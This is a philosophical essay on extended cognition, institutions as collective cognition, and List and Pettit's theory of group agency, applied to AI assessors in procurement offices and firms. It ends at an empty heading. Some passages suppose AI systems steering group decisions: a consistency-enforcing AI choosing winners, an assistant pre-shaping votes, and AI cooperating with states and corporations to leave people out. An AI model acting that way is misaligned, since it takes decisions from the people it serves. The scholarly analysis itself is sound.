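Near land, the team repeats a procedure called the fix cycle. Sailors on either side of the bridge sight landmarks and read their compass bearings. Another sailor records the bearings, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Hutchins describes this as information passing through a series of media, from a sighting to a spoken number, a written entry and a pencil line. The people who surveyed the coast and printed the chart did some of the work years earlier.

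Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from those of their members, because they depend on how the group is organised. Some of these group properties are bad. In his simulations of communities of simple neural networks, more communication was not always better, which agrees with the experiments in which people made worse estimates after seeing one another's.

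AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, also notes that overlapping knowledge is important. A sailor who has taken bearings before is more likely to spot a bad one when plotting it. If software took all the bearings, future plotters might never learn to recognize a bad one, even if the software made fewer mistakes than the sailors.

The two theories differ in their unit of analysis. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that extended-mind theory concerns when an outside resource belongs to one individual's cognitive system, while distributed cognition concerns how people, artefacts and practices divide cognitive work. Sandberg's phrase "collective extended cognition" draws on both. For an institution, the ship is usually the better model, because the law does not extend the mind of a single Otto.

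### The argument from queues to AI

Sandberg has worked on this subject for a long time. Sandberg (2014), in *Smarter policymaking through improved collective cognition?*, already applied the idea of collective cognition to government. The argument he now makes with Holm has five steps:

1. Some coordination problems are too hard for individuals to solve on their own.
2. Law, markets and queues solve them by storing and processing knowledge outside any one person's head.
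3. These institutions are therefore extended cognition, and not just metaphorically.
4. Software, and AI in particular, can extend cognition too (the continuity thesis).
5. AI can therefore enter the same system, and may come to do most of its work.

The word "hard" in the opening premise covers two difficulties. In some cases nobody knows enough; no single person could work out how much tin every factory in the world should use. In others, everyone knows the answer but nobody trusts the others to act on it. Hobbes's warring individuals can all see that peace would be better, but the first to disarm might be killed. They lack assurance more than knowledge. A sovereign provides that assurance through punishment, which does not look much like thinking.

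The regularity that Sandberg credits to law gives a partial answer. A shopkeeper who sells on credit to a stranger does not have to judge the stranger's character if a court will enforce the debt, because the court is easier to predict than the stranger. Enforcement therefore saves people some thinking, though it still requires bailiffs to collect the money.

The claim that institutions store and process knowledge is the easiest to accept. In a queue, people's positions record the order in which they arrived, and the rule of serving whoever is at the front determines who is next, so nobody has to remember who came first. The procurement office keeps bids sealed until the deadline, a rule that preserves a lesson about favouritism its two officials may never have had to learn themselves. Markets store and process knowledge through prices. In an example the economist Friedrich Hayek gave in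 1945, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, and users all over the world economise on it without knowing which happened.

Cognition outside any one person's head still depends on people. A rule on paper changes nothing until somebody applies it, and prices move because traders act on what they know. Sandberg makes the same point when he describes these artefacts as powered by autonomous human action.

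### Law as a natural intelligence singleton

Within a state, law is close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The highest court gives final answers, and the state can compel people to obey them. The intelligence in Sandberg's "natural intelligence singleton" is natural because human brains do the judging, although people built the system.

Law can qualify under Bostrom's definition without one mind at the top, because the definition requires only a single decision-making order. Judges disagree and legislatures pass conflicting statutes, but citizens can mostly predict what will happen if they break a contract.

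Law resembles a singleton less closely between states than within them, because no court can reliably compel a powerful state to obey it. Sandberg begins with global coordination failures such as war and pandemics, where a singleton is most needed, yet the system he describes is one that "each human society" lives within. This difference does not refute his claim about individual societies, but it makes the success of domestic law poor evidence that a similar system, with or without AI, would work for the world.

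### Being connected to thinking and being part of it

The step from "institutions process knowledge" to "institutions are cognition" is the most disputed. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that being connected to a thinking process is different from being part of it, and they call confusing the two the coupling-constitution fallacy. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves are likewise coupled to the muscles they contract, but they are not part of those muscles.

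Something else must then distinguish thinking from other processes. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking involves "nonderived content", meaning representations whose meaning does not come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. By this test, statutes, contracts and price tags are things people think about, not parts of the thinking itself.

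Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, starts with the example of a single cell in a monkey's visual system, which does not see a spiral but is part of a system that does. Similarly, Otto's notebook can be part of a system that thinks without thinking itself. For that, the coupling has to be of the right kind, with information that is reliably available and that Otto trusts.

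Clark addresses content by imagining Martians who store pictures of written text in their brains and read them later. The stored text has only conventional meaning, but most people would still count it as part of the Martians' memory. He argues that the text counts because it is ready to guide behaviour when needed, and that when Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes thoughts that have content of their own.

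That is a good defence of Otto, who was a thinker before he had a notebook, but it is harder to say whose thinking the law extends. Most citizens have never read the statutes that govern them, so the law fails Otto's conditions for nearly everyone except lawyers. If it extends the thinking of society as a whole, somebody first has to show that society is a cognitive system. Hutchins showed in detail how a handful of sailors with one task could be such a system, but nobody has done the same for a country.

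Sandberg and Holm in particular face a further problem. Clark's defence relies on somebody with thoughts of their own reading the notebook. A statute can become part of a thinking process in the same way when a judge reads it. But if software reads the statute, decides the case and sends out the decision, the defence applies only if the software's states have content of their own. Clark mentions a more radical view on which symbols get their meaning from their role in guiding behaviour within a larger system, and software could meet that condition. The argument that institutions are cognition is therefore strongest when people run them, but Sandberg and Holm want to apply it to a society in which AI does most of the work.

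### Cognitive bloat and the price system

Another objection is that the thesis counts too much as part of the mind. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a phone with internet access might give its owner millions of beliefs about people and places the owner has never heard of. Philosophers call this cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers can block it by requiring that the person consciously accepted the information earlier, but they were unsure about that condition. Without it, they have to rely on how often and how automatically people consult their phones, and many people do so constantly.

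Treating institutions as extended cognition also leads to bloat, where too many things count as cognition. If two villages keep their animals on opposite banks of a river, the river can solve a coordination problem by preventing disputes over grazing, but it would be odd to call it part of the villagers' thinking. A row of boundary stones is a better candidate, because people put them there to represent an agreement. Sandberg's description of institutions as "culturally evolved cognitive artifacts" would exclude the river but still include money, road markings and school bells. If nearly everything people make to keep order counts as cognition, then we learn little about AI from the claim that it is becoming part of society's cognition.

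A different doubt is whether institutions think or only process information. The price of tin carries information from miners to factories, but it does not seem to think. Adams and Aizawa point out that DVD players, radios and inkjet printers also process information, and nobody supposes that they think. They add that brains can use language, recognise faces and drive cars because they process information differently from such devices. Software can now do all three, so these abilities no longer separate brains from machines, but the DVD player example still shows that processing information is not enough for thinking.

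A defender of the market can reply, as Clark did about the brain cell, that the candidate for thinking is the whole market, not the price. But then the market has to do something that counts as thinking. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reject the charge that the extended mind rests on a fallacy, but argue that cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its representations mean.

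A legal system arguably takes responsibility for its meanings. When a court misreads a statute, a higher court can point out the mistake, give reasons and overturn the ruling. In a market, a price that was too high falls without anyone retracting it. A queue has even less claim to responsibility for its meanings. By this test, law is the best candidate for cognition among Sandberg and Holm's three examples, and the queue is the worst.

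Markets can still be accurate without thinking. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), a review of Runciman's *The Handover*, reports his view that the modern faith in markets comes from the wisdom of crowds. The reviewer dismisses as nonsense the idea that the market is an oracle. A market's accuracy depends on what its traders know and how independent their errors are, and a good forecasting record would not settle whether it has a mind.

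Most of the practical argument, however, does not require that institutions literally take part in cognition. If an institution works by passing records through a series of steps, software that can perform those steps can take them over, whether or not anyone calls the result thinking. The stronger claim matters mainly for ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If institutions are literally part of people's minds, a company that secretly alters the procurement office's assessor may be doing something closer to tampering with the officials' memories than to damaging their equipment.

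### Whether AI continues what institutions began

The continuity thesis rests on the parity principle. If only the job a system does matters, what it is made of should make no difference. Patients waiting for a doctor can stand in line, take numbered paper tickets or join a list on their phones. All three keep the same order, so it would be strange to say that the queue stopped doing its job when it moved onto a computer.

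But an AI system can do more than keep a list. It might reorder the patients by how ill they seem, which requires a judgment that no earlier kind of queue made by itself. Otto's notebook, similarly, could replace his memory for addresses but could not decide for him which exhibition was worth seeing. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts the comparison between AI and calculators or search engines when people hand over procedures or fact-finding, but not when they hand over "integrative reasoning", the work of synthesis, argument and evaluation. Language models can do that work directly, so a person can skip the effort through which they would have learned to do it.

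Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work that people produce with generative AI. It lies between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and ordinary extended cognition. An official who asks the assessor to draft the reasons for an award may choose to adopt and sign a reason that he or she had never considered. This does not happen with the register of suppliers, because it contains only what people have entered.

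In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) conclude that "Digital Andy", a chatbot they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy, is not an extended AI system, although the case for calling it one seems intuitive at first. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them in a database outside the language model. When someone asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. The model's parameters do not change, so its ability to answer as Clark would depends partly on the database.

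Smart and colleagues were asking whether an AI's cognition extends into a database, not whether a person's extends into an AI. But institutions will contain many AIs that use databases, including any assessor that looks up old contracts before it scores a new bid. Regular retrieval from an external store is evidently not enough to make the model and the store one extended system. Smart and colleagues expect the theory to help engineers build systems that qualify, so their verdict counts against quickly inferring extended cognition from software more than against the continuity thesis itself.

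Replacing people with software also changes what a system depends on, even if the system performs the same function. Markets and courts have needed people who pursue their own aims, notice injustices and bring cases. Sandberg's "serfdom conclusion", that handing over one's autonomy could become rational, follows only if the system no longer needs such people. The continuity thesis makes that conceivable but does not show that it will happen.

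Sandberg expects AI to change the balance between transaction costs, economies of scale and cognitive labour, which is why AI may come to do *most* of the work. If an official needs half a day to read a bid, the office will ask for few bids and short ones. If an AI assessor can read each in seconds, the office can split its contracts into smaller lots and invite hundreds of bids, more than its officials could read. The AI then does most of the reading, but the officials may still make the most important decisions, so a count of tasks would not show whether the AI or the officials had more influence on the awards.

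### Processing information without being an agent

An institution can process information without having any aims. Suppose the procurement office receives forty bids for a school-meals contract. The assessor reduces thousands of pages to forty scores, one official corrects three of them after calling former customers, and both officials sign the award. The office has used more information than any of its members could have handled alone.

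Now suppose that one official always prefers the cheapest bid, the other prefers local firms, and whoever is on duty settles the close cases. Over a year, some awards follow one preference and some follow the other, and nobody notices or tries to reconcile them. Each official has goals, and the assessor has a scoring rule, but the office has no goal that its awards consistently serve. The office processes information well enough to buy school meals, but it is not a group agent, because a group agent has its own representations and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency.

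For the same reason, we can't infer anything about a state's goals from the share of its paperwork that AI handles. Even if software processed every tax return and permit in a country, both the country and the software might lack a unified purpose.

In *The Handover*, Runciman argues that thinking and acting can occur separately in groups, as they can in machines. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing. A group of mathematicians can think about a problem together without doing anything in the world, and labourers on a building site can act together on a plan they were never consulted about.

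Runciman calls Hobbes's state an artificial agent but not an AI. The historian George Dyson had compared Leviathan to a distributed artificial organism, an early picture of a thinking machine. Runciman finds the idea attractive but says it doesn't fit the text, because Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own and believes that groups tend to be stupider than their members. In Runciman's reading, the state gets its power from coordinating many people's movements, as a watch coordinates its wheels.

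Reviewers sometimes blur this distinction. Smith's *Cyborgs Old & New* describes Runciman's states and corporations as "artificial intelligences" with peculiar ways of "thinking", which is closer to Sandberg's position than to what Runciman says about Hobbes. Institutions could be cognition, as Sandberg claims, without being agents, and states and corporations could be agents, as Runciman claims, without thinking. Both claims could be true of the same state, but each needs its own evidence. A record of wars fought and debts repaid shows that a state can act, while a study like Hutchins's would show whether it has cognitive properties of its own.

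Runciman's comparison also suggests why AI might fit into institutions so easily. He argues that modern states and corporations spread around the world because their design works with very different people in very different places, as the prosperity of both Denmark and South Korea shows. Hobbes wanted a state that even fools could run. An office that defines each job so that almost anyone can do it has already specified much of what software would need to do that job.

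Until recently, a state or company that needed a judgment had to get it from a person, which gave people some power over the institutions they had built. Now AI can also supply judgments. Runciman raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate in new ways that leave people out.

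## When a group is an agent in its own right

If a procurement office's awards follow one official's preference in spring and another's in autumn, the office has no goal of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what such an office would need to have one. They hold that some groups are agents as literally as people and animals are, although a group consists only of its members and their organisation. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's version of this view as the most systematic recent account of collective agency.

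### Representations, goals and action

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has representational states, which encode how things are, has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and can interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions.

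According to *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023), an agent has to pursue its goals across varied circumstances. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but few people would call it an agent, because it copes with only one variation, the angle of the sun. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright does qualify, because it adjusts to objects of different sizes and shapes in different places. It still qualifies if poor light sometimes misleads it, or if it knocks a cup off the table.

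The procurement office could meet the same conditions. Its files record which bidders are solvent and what the work should cost. The city has told it to obtain reliable services at a fair price, and it acts by awarding contracts. But the records, the goal and the awards have to be consistent with one another. If the office accepted that a bidder was qualified, that the price was fair and that these two facts were enough for an award, but still refused the award, nobody could say what the refusal was based on.

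Groups also have to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to reduce spending elsewhere. If they decide each question separately, they may promise lower taxes, higher defence spending and no cuts elsewhere.

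### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the city gives the AI assessor a vote alongside the two officials. All three members agree that a bidder should win a contract if and only if it is qualified and its price is fair, but they disagree about one bid.

| | Is the bidder qualified? | Is the price fair? | Should it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
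| AI assessor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two members think the bidder is qualified and two think the price is fair, but only official A thinks both.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, one majority finds that a valid contract existed, another finds that the defendant's behaviour would breach it, and a third finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because a group must choose between following the majority of its members on every question and being consistent.

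The dilemma can matter even if it is rare. If the three members answered both questions by tossing coins, their majorities would conflict in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9%. Members who always agreed would never face it. It arises when people oppose the same decision for different reasons, and such decisions are often the ones that most need an explanation.

Combined numerical estimates can conflict too. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. But the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averaging also produces a mismatch. Dietrich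 and List note that combining the outputs of several AI agents raises the same kind of problem.

### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that none can, if it has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of individual judgments, provided each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
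- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem states that no rule meeting all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if they include either each proposition or its negation, consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include everything that follows logically from them. The theorem holds for any group of two or more members whose questions include two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction.

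The disputed bid is enough to prove the result for three members. Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many members support it. The statements "the bidder is qualified", "the price is fair" and "the bidder should not win" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the bidder is unqualified, the price is unfair and the bidder should win, which is also contradictory.

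Larger odd-numbered groups face the same problem if the extra members come in pairs, with one member of each pair saying yes to everything and the other saying no. A group with an even number of members can split equally over whether the bidder should win. Anonymity and systematicity then require the group to accept both answers or neither.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, as List and Pettit acknowledge, since a group may have good reason to treat grounds and conclusions differently. Later theorems use other conditions. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) uses conditions inspired by Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, including that the group accepts any judgment its members hold unanimously and that no single member dictates the group's judgments. Whether a rule can meet these conditions depends on how the propositions are connected.

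### Ways out and what they cost

The procurement office can avoid the problem by giving up systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote on qualification and price, and the award follows from the results. The bidder wins, although two of the three members think it should not. The office has a stated reason for its decision, but it has overruled most of its members on the award, the question that matters most to the bidder.

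A group can even overrule all of its members. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each claim, so a premise-based procedure approves it.

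With a conclusion-based procedure, the office votes only on the award. The bidder loses, as most members wanted, but the office cannot explain why, because a majority rejects both the claim that the bidder was unqualified and the claim that its price was too high. The office has made a decision, but its judgment on the grounds is incomplete.

The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose each of the three members is right about each condition 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. When a bidder deserves to win, the premise-based procedure gives it the contract in 61% of cases and the conclusion-based procedure in 49%. When exactly one condition fails, the premise-based procedure correctly refuses the award in 83% of cases, and the conclusion-based procedure does so in 89%. An office that worries more about hiring a bad contractor than about losing a good one might therefore prefer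 the conclusion-based procedure, even though it makes refusals harder to explain.

A group can also stay consistent by declining to take a view on some propositions. If it has to judge *k* propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes to accept any view guarantees consistency. The disputed bid involves three propositions, so the threshold is more than two-thirds, and all three members of the office would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any proposition about the bid, so the office would have no opinion on it and the school might be left without meals.

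There is also no neutral way to decide which propositions are the premises. An official who is sure that a bid is bad may take that as a reason to look again at the price. List and Pettit point out that a proposition one person treats as a conclusion can serve as a premise for someone else.

### How a group can differ from its members

The premise-based office illustrates supervenience, which means that a group's attitudes depend on its members and how they are organised. The office's judgments cannot change unless a member's judgment or the procedure changes, but nobody can work out the office's view of an award just by asking the members whether they favour it.

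On another bid, for example, official A again thinks the bidder is qualified and the price fair, but official B and the assessor now reject both claims. The votes on the award are the same as for the disputed bid, with A in favour and the other two against, but this time the office refuses the award under the premise-based procedure. It reaches opposite decisions in the two cases although each member's opinion of the award is the same.

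The difference comes from the members' opinions on the other questions. List calls this dependence "holistic" because the group's judgment on one proposition can depend on the members' judgments on all the propositions. He and Pettit can therefore deny that groups have mysterious minds of their own while holding that a group's judgments may differ from those of most or all of its members. Such judgments may not be enough to make the group an agent, since a spreadsheet could apply the premise-based procedure.

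### An AI system that keeps the group consistent

List and Pettit wrote about human groups, but one of their solutions also describes an AI system whose job is to make a group's judgments consistent. In the "authority strategy", a group gives up anonymity and lets one member, or a few, settle its judgments. In a milder version, that member steps in only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal. List and Pettit think company directors often have this role implicitly, with a shareholder revolt as the last appeal.

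How much power the AI gains depends on its instructions. If the officials have already chosen the premise-based procedure, the AI only has to carry it out. But if they just tell it to remove inconsistencies, it has to choose which majority judgment to overrule. For the disputed bid, it could decide that the bidder should win, that the bidder is unqualified or that the price is unfair. Choosing the judgments closest to the members' own does not settle the matter, since each option contradicts four of their nine answers. So an AI without a vote could decide who gets the contract and the official reason for it.

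The assessor would have this power only when majorities conflict, which might be a small share of cases. But suppliers, officials and politicians are likely to fight hardest over those cases. If the assessor also had a vote, it could help create a conflict and then resolve it.

Researchers already use a similar arrangement among AI agents. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one representative agent receives the others' answers and is told to reach "a single, coherent conclusion", but not which answers to set aside. However, it answers separate multiple-choice questions, so it has less discretion than it would in an office where one judgment constrains the next.

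An AI could also influence members before they vote. List and Pettit call the human version the convergence strategy. If the members can line up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, majority voting is consistent in any odd-numbered group, because the member in the middle is always on the winning side. An assistant that circulated drafts and answered objections might get a divided office to line up this way without overruling anybody. But it would have shaped the judgments that the office then counts, and members who relied on it would probably share its mistakes.

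The AI could have the more modest job of remembering past rulings. Few officials can recall every ruling of the past ten years, but software could flag that today's refusal contradicts an award made in March and let the officials decide which one was wrong. That would make the office more consistent, and so more like an agent, while people still chose its goals. They would have to trust the software to report inconvenient conflicts as reliably as convenient ones.

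### Group agents as AI on social hardware

In List's view, group agents can count as a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic "hardware". He relies on functionalism, the view that agency depends on how a system works, so agents can run on cells, chips or people who follow procedures. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other institutions that can be understood as computations. List expects the boundaries between kinds of hardware to blur, and gives "technologically augmented social systems" as an example.

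Designers of committees and designers of AI systems both have to combine information from different sources, keep the result consistent and revise it when circumstances change. Anyone who rejects AI agency only because machines lack brains has to explain how a company, which has no brain either, could be an agent, or deny that it is one.

List acknowledges an important difference between group agents and AI systems. An ordinary group agent is made up of people, so its attitudes supervene on theirs. An AI system's designers and operators influence it causally, but its attitudes do not supervene on theirs, just as an adult's beliefs do not supervene on those of their parents.

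A hybrid collective has both kinds of relationship. Suppose an overnight software update makes the assessor stricter about debt, so the office rejects a firm it would have accepted the day before. The office's judgment has changed, although no official has changed their mind and the procedure is the same. That judgment still supervenes on the members if the assessor counts as one, but it no longer supervenes on the people. Even thorough interviews with the officials could miss why the office changed its view.

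### Whether group agency is a manner of speaking

Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players. List argues that if such explanations are indispensable, we have a provisional reason to believe that these group agents are real, as we do with gravity. Individualists reply that the explanations are shorthand, so "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means only that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to do so.

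Both sides of this dispute use the discursive dilemma, so it does not settle the question. According to Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, researchers who model politics through individual choices typically take aggregation problems to show that groups are not rational decision-makers. List and Pettit conclude from the same problems that we need collective agents to explain how groups behave.

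Lars Moen sides with the individualists, and his best argument concerns strategic voting. Suppose official B is determined to stop the disputed award and knows how the others will vote. The office uses the premise-based procedure, so B votes that the bidder is unqualified, without believing it. Two of the three members now reject the bidder's qualifications, and the award fails, as it would have under the conclusion-based procedure. B's wishes decided the matter, even though the procedure was supposed to give the office a view independent of its members' wishes. Someone who knew what B wanted could have predicted the result without treating the office as an agent.

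Strategic voting can also leave a group with "beliefs" that nobody in it holds. Members of a party might all accept that emissions warm the planet, yet most might vote against the statement to avoid having to support a climate policy. To explain the party's position, one has to look at what its members want. Moen (2023) argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that group agency is just a fiction.

A defender of group agency can point out that B needed to know the other votes and to care more about the award than about honest findings. Without the procedure, B would have had no reason to lie about the bidder's qualifications. But individualists can include the procedure in their explanation without adding a group agent, just as we can explain a chess game by its players and rules without adding a third player.

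In an office of three, the individualist explanation is usually better, because an observer can keep track of three members. It is much less useful for a firm with 50,000 employees that has served the same market for decades while nearly all of its staff have changed. Pettit stresses that a corporation has ways of updating its attitudes that survive such changes. An observer may predict more about such a firm by assuming that it wants to keep its market share than through any practicable study of its members, even if a complete account of the members would predict as much.

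### Agents as whatever is best predicted as one

List and the interpretationists both accept group agents, but for different reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, holds that something is an agent if treating it as one is a useful and rich source of predictions. Deborah Tollefsen has defended this approach for groups. Asking what a firm wants often helps predict what it will do, whereas predicting a volcano calls for physics.

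This view is attractive because it applies the same standard to people, groups and machines. People recognise agency in one another from behaviour, without inspecting brains, and it would be arbitrary to demand more from a company or a machine. The view also doesn't require finding where in a company a belief is stored.

List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. The difference would matter if behaviour could mislead. Suppose a retired official left sealed instructions naming the winners of an office's contracts for the next ten years, and the choices happen to look like a careful buyer's. Outsiders could predict the awards by assuming that the office wants good value. List could say that the evidence misled them, because nobody in the office represents anything about the bidders.

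An interpretationist can say nearly the same. If the next winner on the list went bankrupt, a careful buyer would choose someone else, but the office would still sign the contract, so predictions that treat it as a careful buyer would fail. If predictions must cover changed circumstances as well as the actual record, the two views will rarely disagree about a real group.

They may still disagree about whether agency depends on who is doing the predicting. A supplier has to ask what the assessor is looking for, while the assessor's developers might calculate its output from the code. If agency depends on what a particular observer finds useful, the assessor could be an agent for the supplier and a mechanism for the developers. Interpretationists can answer that the pattern is there for anyone to use, including developers who don't need it. But that answer moves them closer to List, since it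 makes agency more a fact about the system and less about the observer.

### Shared intentions

Another tradition starts with what people have in mind when they act together. In Michael Bratman's account, two people who paint a house together each intend that they paint it together, have compatible plans for doing so, and know all this about one another. Margaret Gilbert's account depends on joint commitment. If two people are walking together and one wanders off without a word, the other is entitled to object, because neither was free to end the walk without the other's agreement.

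These accounts explain acting together better than they explain group agency, because a group can share an intention without being an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain and save a drowning child. They share an intention, but the group has no lasting purposes and no procedure for making new plans, so nothing about it determines what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A corporation has lasting purposes and such a procedure.

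Pettit does not think it is necessary either. He requires only that members knowingly go along with their roles and accept the roles of others. A worker who cares only about the wage can be part of a group agent, and so can one who took the job to avoid starving. Ants and bees form group agents without such acquiescence, but Pettit thinks human beings cannot.

A critic of hybrid group agents can build a good case from Gilbert's account. If official B stops checking bids without telling anyone, official A can complain that B has let the office down, but if the assessor stops checking them, A reports a fault. The officials can have obligations to each other, while the assessor may have none. A group held together by reliable software might then look like a joint enterprise without being one. The emphasis on intentions also has experimental work behind it. *The Intentional Synchronization of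 Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of Michael Tomasello, who uses experiments to study how people came to align their intentions. Findings about people do not show whether machines can do something similar.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that human-machine systems can have collective intentions without shared consciousness, if they meet functional criteria such as aligned goals and stable interaction. A simpler answer is that the critic may be right that the assessor has no intentions, but the office could still be an agent, just as people have intentions though their kidneys do not. The two officials could share an intention to buy well and use the assessor to carry it out. The assessor would then be part of how the office acts, but not a party to its commitments. This answer becomes less convincing as the assessor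 begins to choose the office's plans.

### A crowd, a market and two firms

The accounts agree about easy cases and come apart when a firm's human members do little more than approve what an AI proposes.

| Case | Does it have its own representations and goals? | Is it easier to predict as one agent? | Do the members share an intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on a street | No | No | No |
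| A market | It carries information but has no goal | Seldom | No |
| An ordinary firm | Yes | Often | Some of them |
| A firm that approves whatever its AI proposes | Yes, though they may be only the AI's | Yes, but predicting the AI may be enough | Perhaps an intention to follow the AI |

For a thoroughgoing individualist, any talk of agents in the first column is shorthand.

Demonstrators may share an intention to reach the parliament building, and List accepts that strikers and villagers can act jointly. But he treats the individuals as the agents unless the group is organised to form and pursue its own goals. The demonstrators could become a group agent by electing a committee that decides what to do after the march.

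A market is harder to rule out as an agent, because it corrects inconsistencies. If the price of tin differs between two cities by more than the cost of transport, traders buy it where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive until the gap closes. In this respect a market may be more consistent than the procurement office. But each trader seeks a profit, and no state of the market represents a goal of the market itself. An agent needs goals as well as consistency, so an AI that made all of an institution's judgments consistent would not by itself make the institution an agent.

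List's favoured example is an ordinary firm. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. Its staff need not all share its goals, which is a problem for accounts of group agency that require shared intentions, but not for Pettit's. Individualists can still explain many of the firm's decisions as bargains between departments. The more these bargains produce contradictory policies, the weaker the case for treating the firm as one agent.

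Suppose a shipping firm's AI forecasts demand, chooses routes and sets prices, and the firm's five directors approve every proposal. The firm has representations and goals and acts on them, probably more consistently than before. The directors may even share an intention to let the AI plan. Pettit, following Hobbes, describes a group agent in which an authorised spokesperson settles what the group seeks and thinks, and the members go along with it. If an AI could be that spokesperson, the shipping firm would be a group agent of this kind.

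However, the firm might qualify as an agent in only a thin sense. If its attitudes copy the AI's, then anyone who knows what the AI will propose knows what the firm will do, and treating the firm as a separate agent adds nothing to the explanation. The same is true of a human dictator whose committee always agrees. Whether the firm is more than a copy of the AI depends on what its directors would have refused, which the minutes may not show. Two boards could have identical minutes even though one firm's AI drops every plan it expects the directors to reject, so that their values shape its proposals without a single veto, while the other firm's directors would sign anything.

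## How to tell whether a mixed group is a collective agent

An experiment could distinguish the two shipping firms with identical minutes. If both boards came to dislike Arctic routes, the AI that anticipates its directors' objections would stop proposing those routes, while the other firm's AI would keep proposing them and its directors would keep signing. Agency depends partly on what a group would do in other circumstances, which minutes don't record, so a good test is to change the circumstances and see how the group responds.

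Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a mathematical definition. Like Dennett, they count a group as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour, regardless of its members' inner lives. But they also require the predictions to hold when somebody intervenes in the group or its surroundings.

### Events, rules and interventions

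The definition uses a causal model with two layers. The first layer contains events, written *V*, such as the assessor's score for a bid, an official's decision and the quality of the school meals that follow. Each event depends on earlier events and on chance. The second layer contains a rule, or "mechanism", for each event. An official's rule is the policy he or she uses to turn scores into awards. One rule can depend on another, as when an official learns that the assessor overrates local firms and starts to give its scores less weight.

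An intervention *y* fixes one or more rules. The remaining rules adjust until they all fit together, and each combination that fits is a "solution". If every member chooses the best policy given everyone else's, the solutions are the Nash equilibria of a game, and there may be several.

A utility function *U* gives each set of events a number, higher for better results. The context *c* is every rule except the one under study. A policy is a best response if no other policy gives a higher expected value of *U*(*V*) in context *c*. A member is an agent with goal *U* if it plays a best response in every possible context, not only the actual one. Jørgensen and colleagues also allow other standards of rationality, such as one that accepts nearly optimal policies.

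By this definition alone, anything is an agent, even a rock, because every behaviour is a best response if all results are worth the same. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would respond differently to the same information in at least two contexts. An official who picks the highest score meets this condition if they would stop doing so when the assessor became unreliable, but not if they would pick it whatever happened.

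### When one agent can stand in for several

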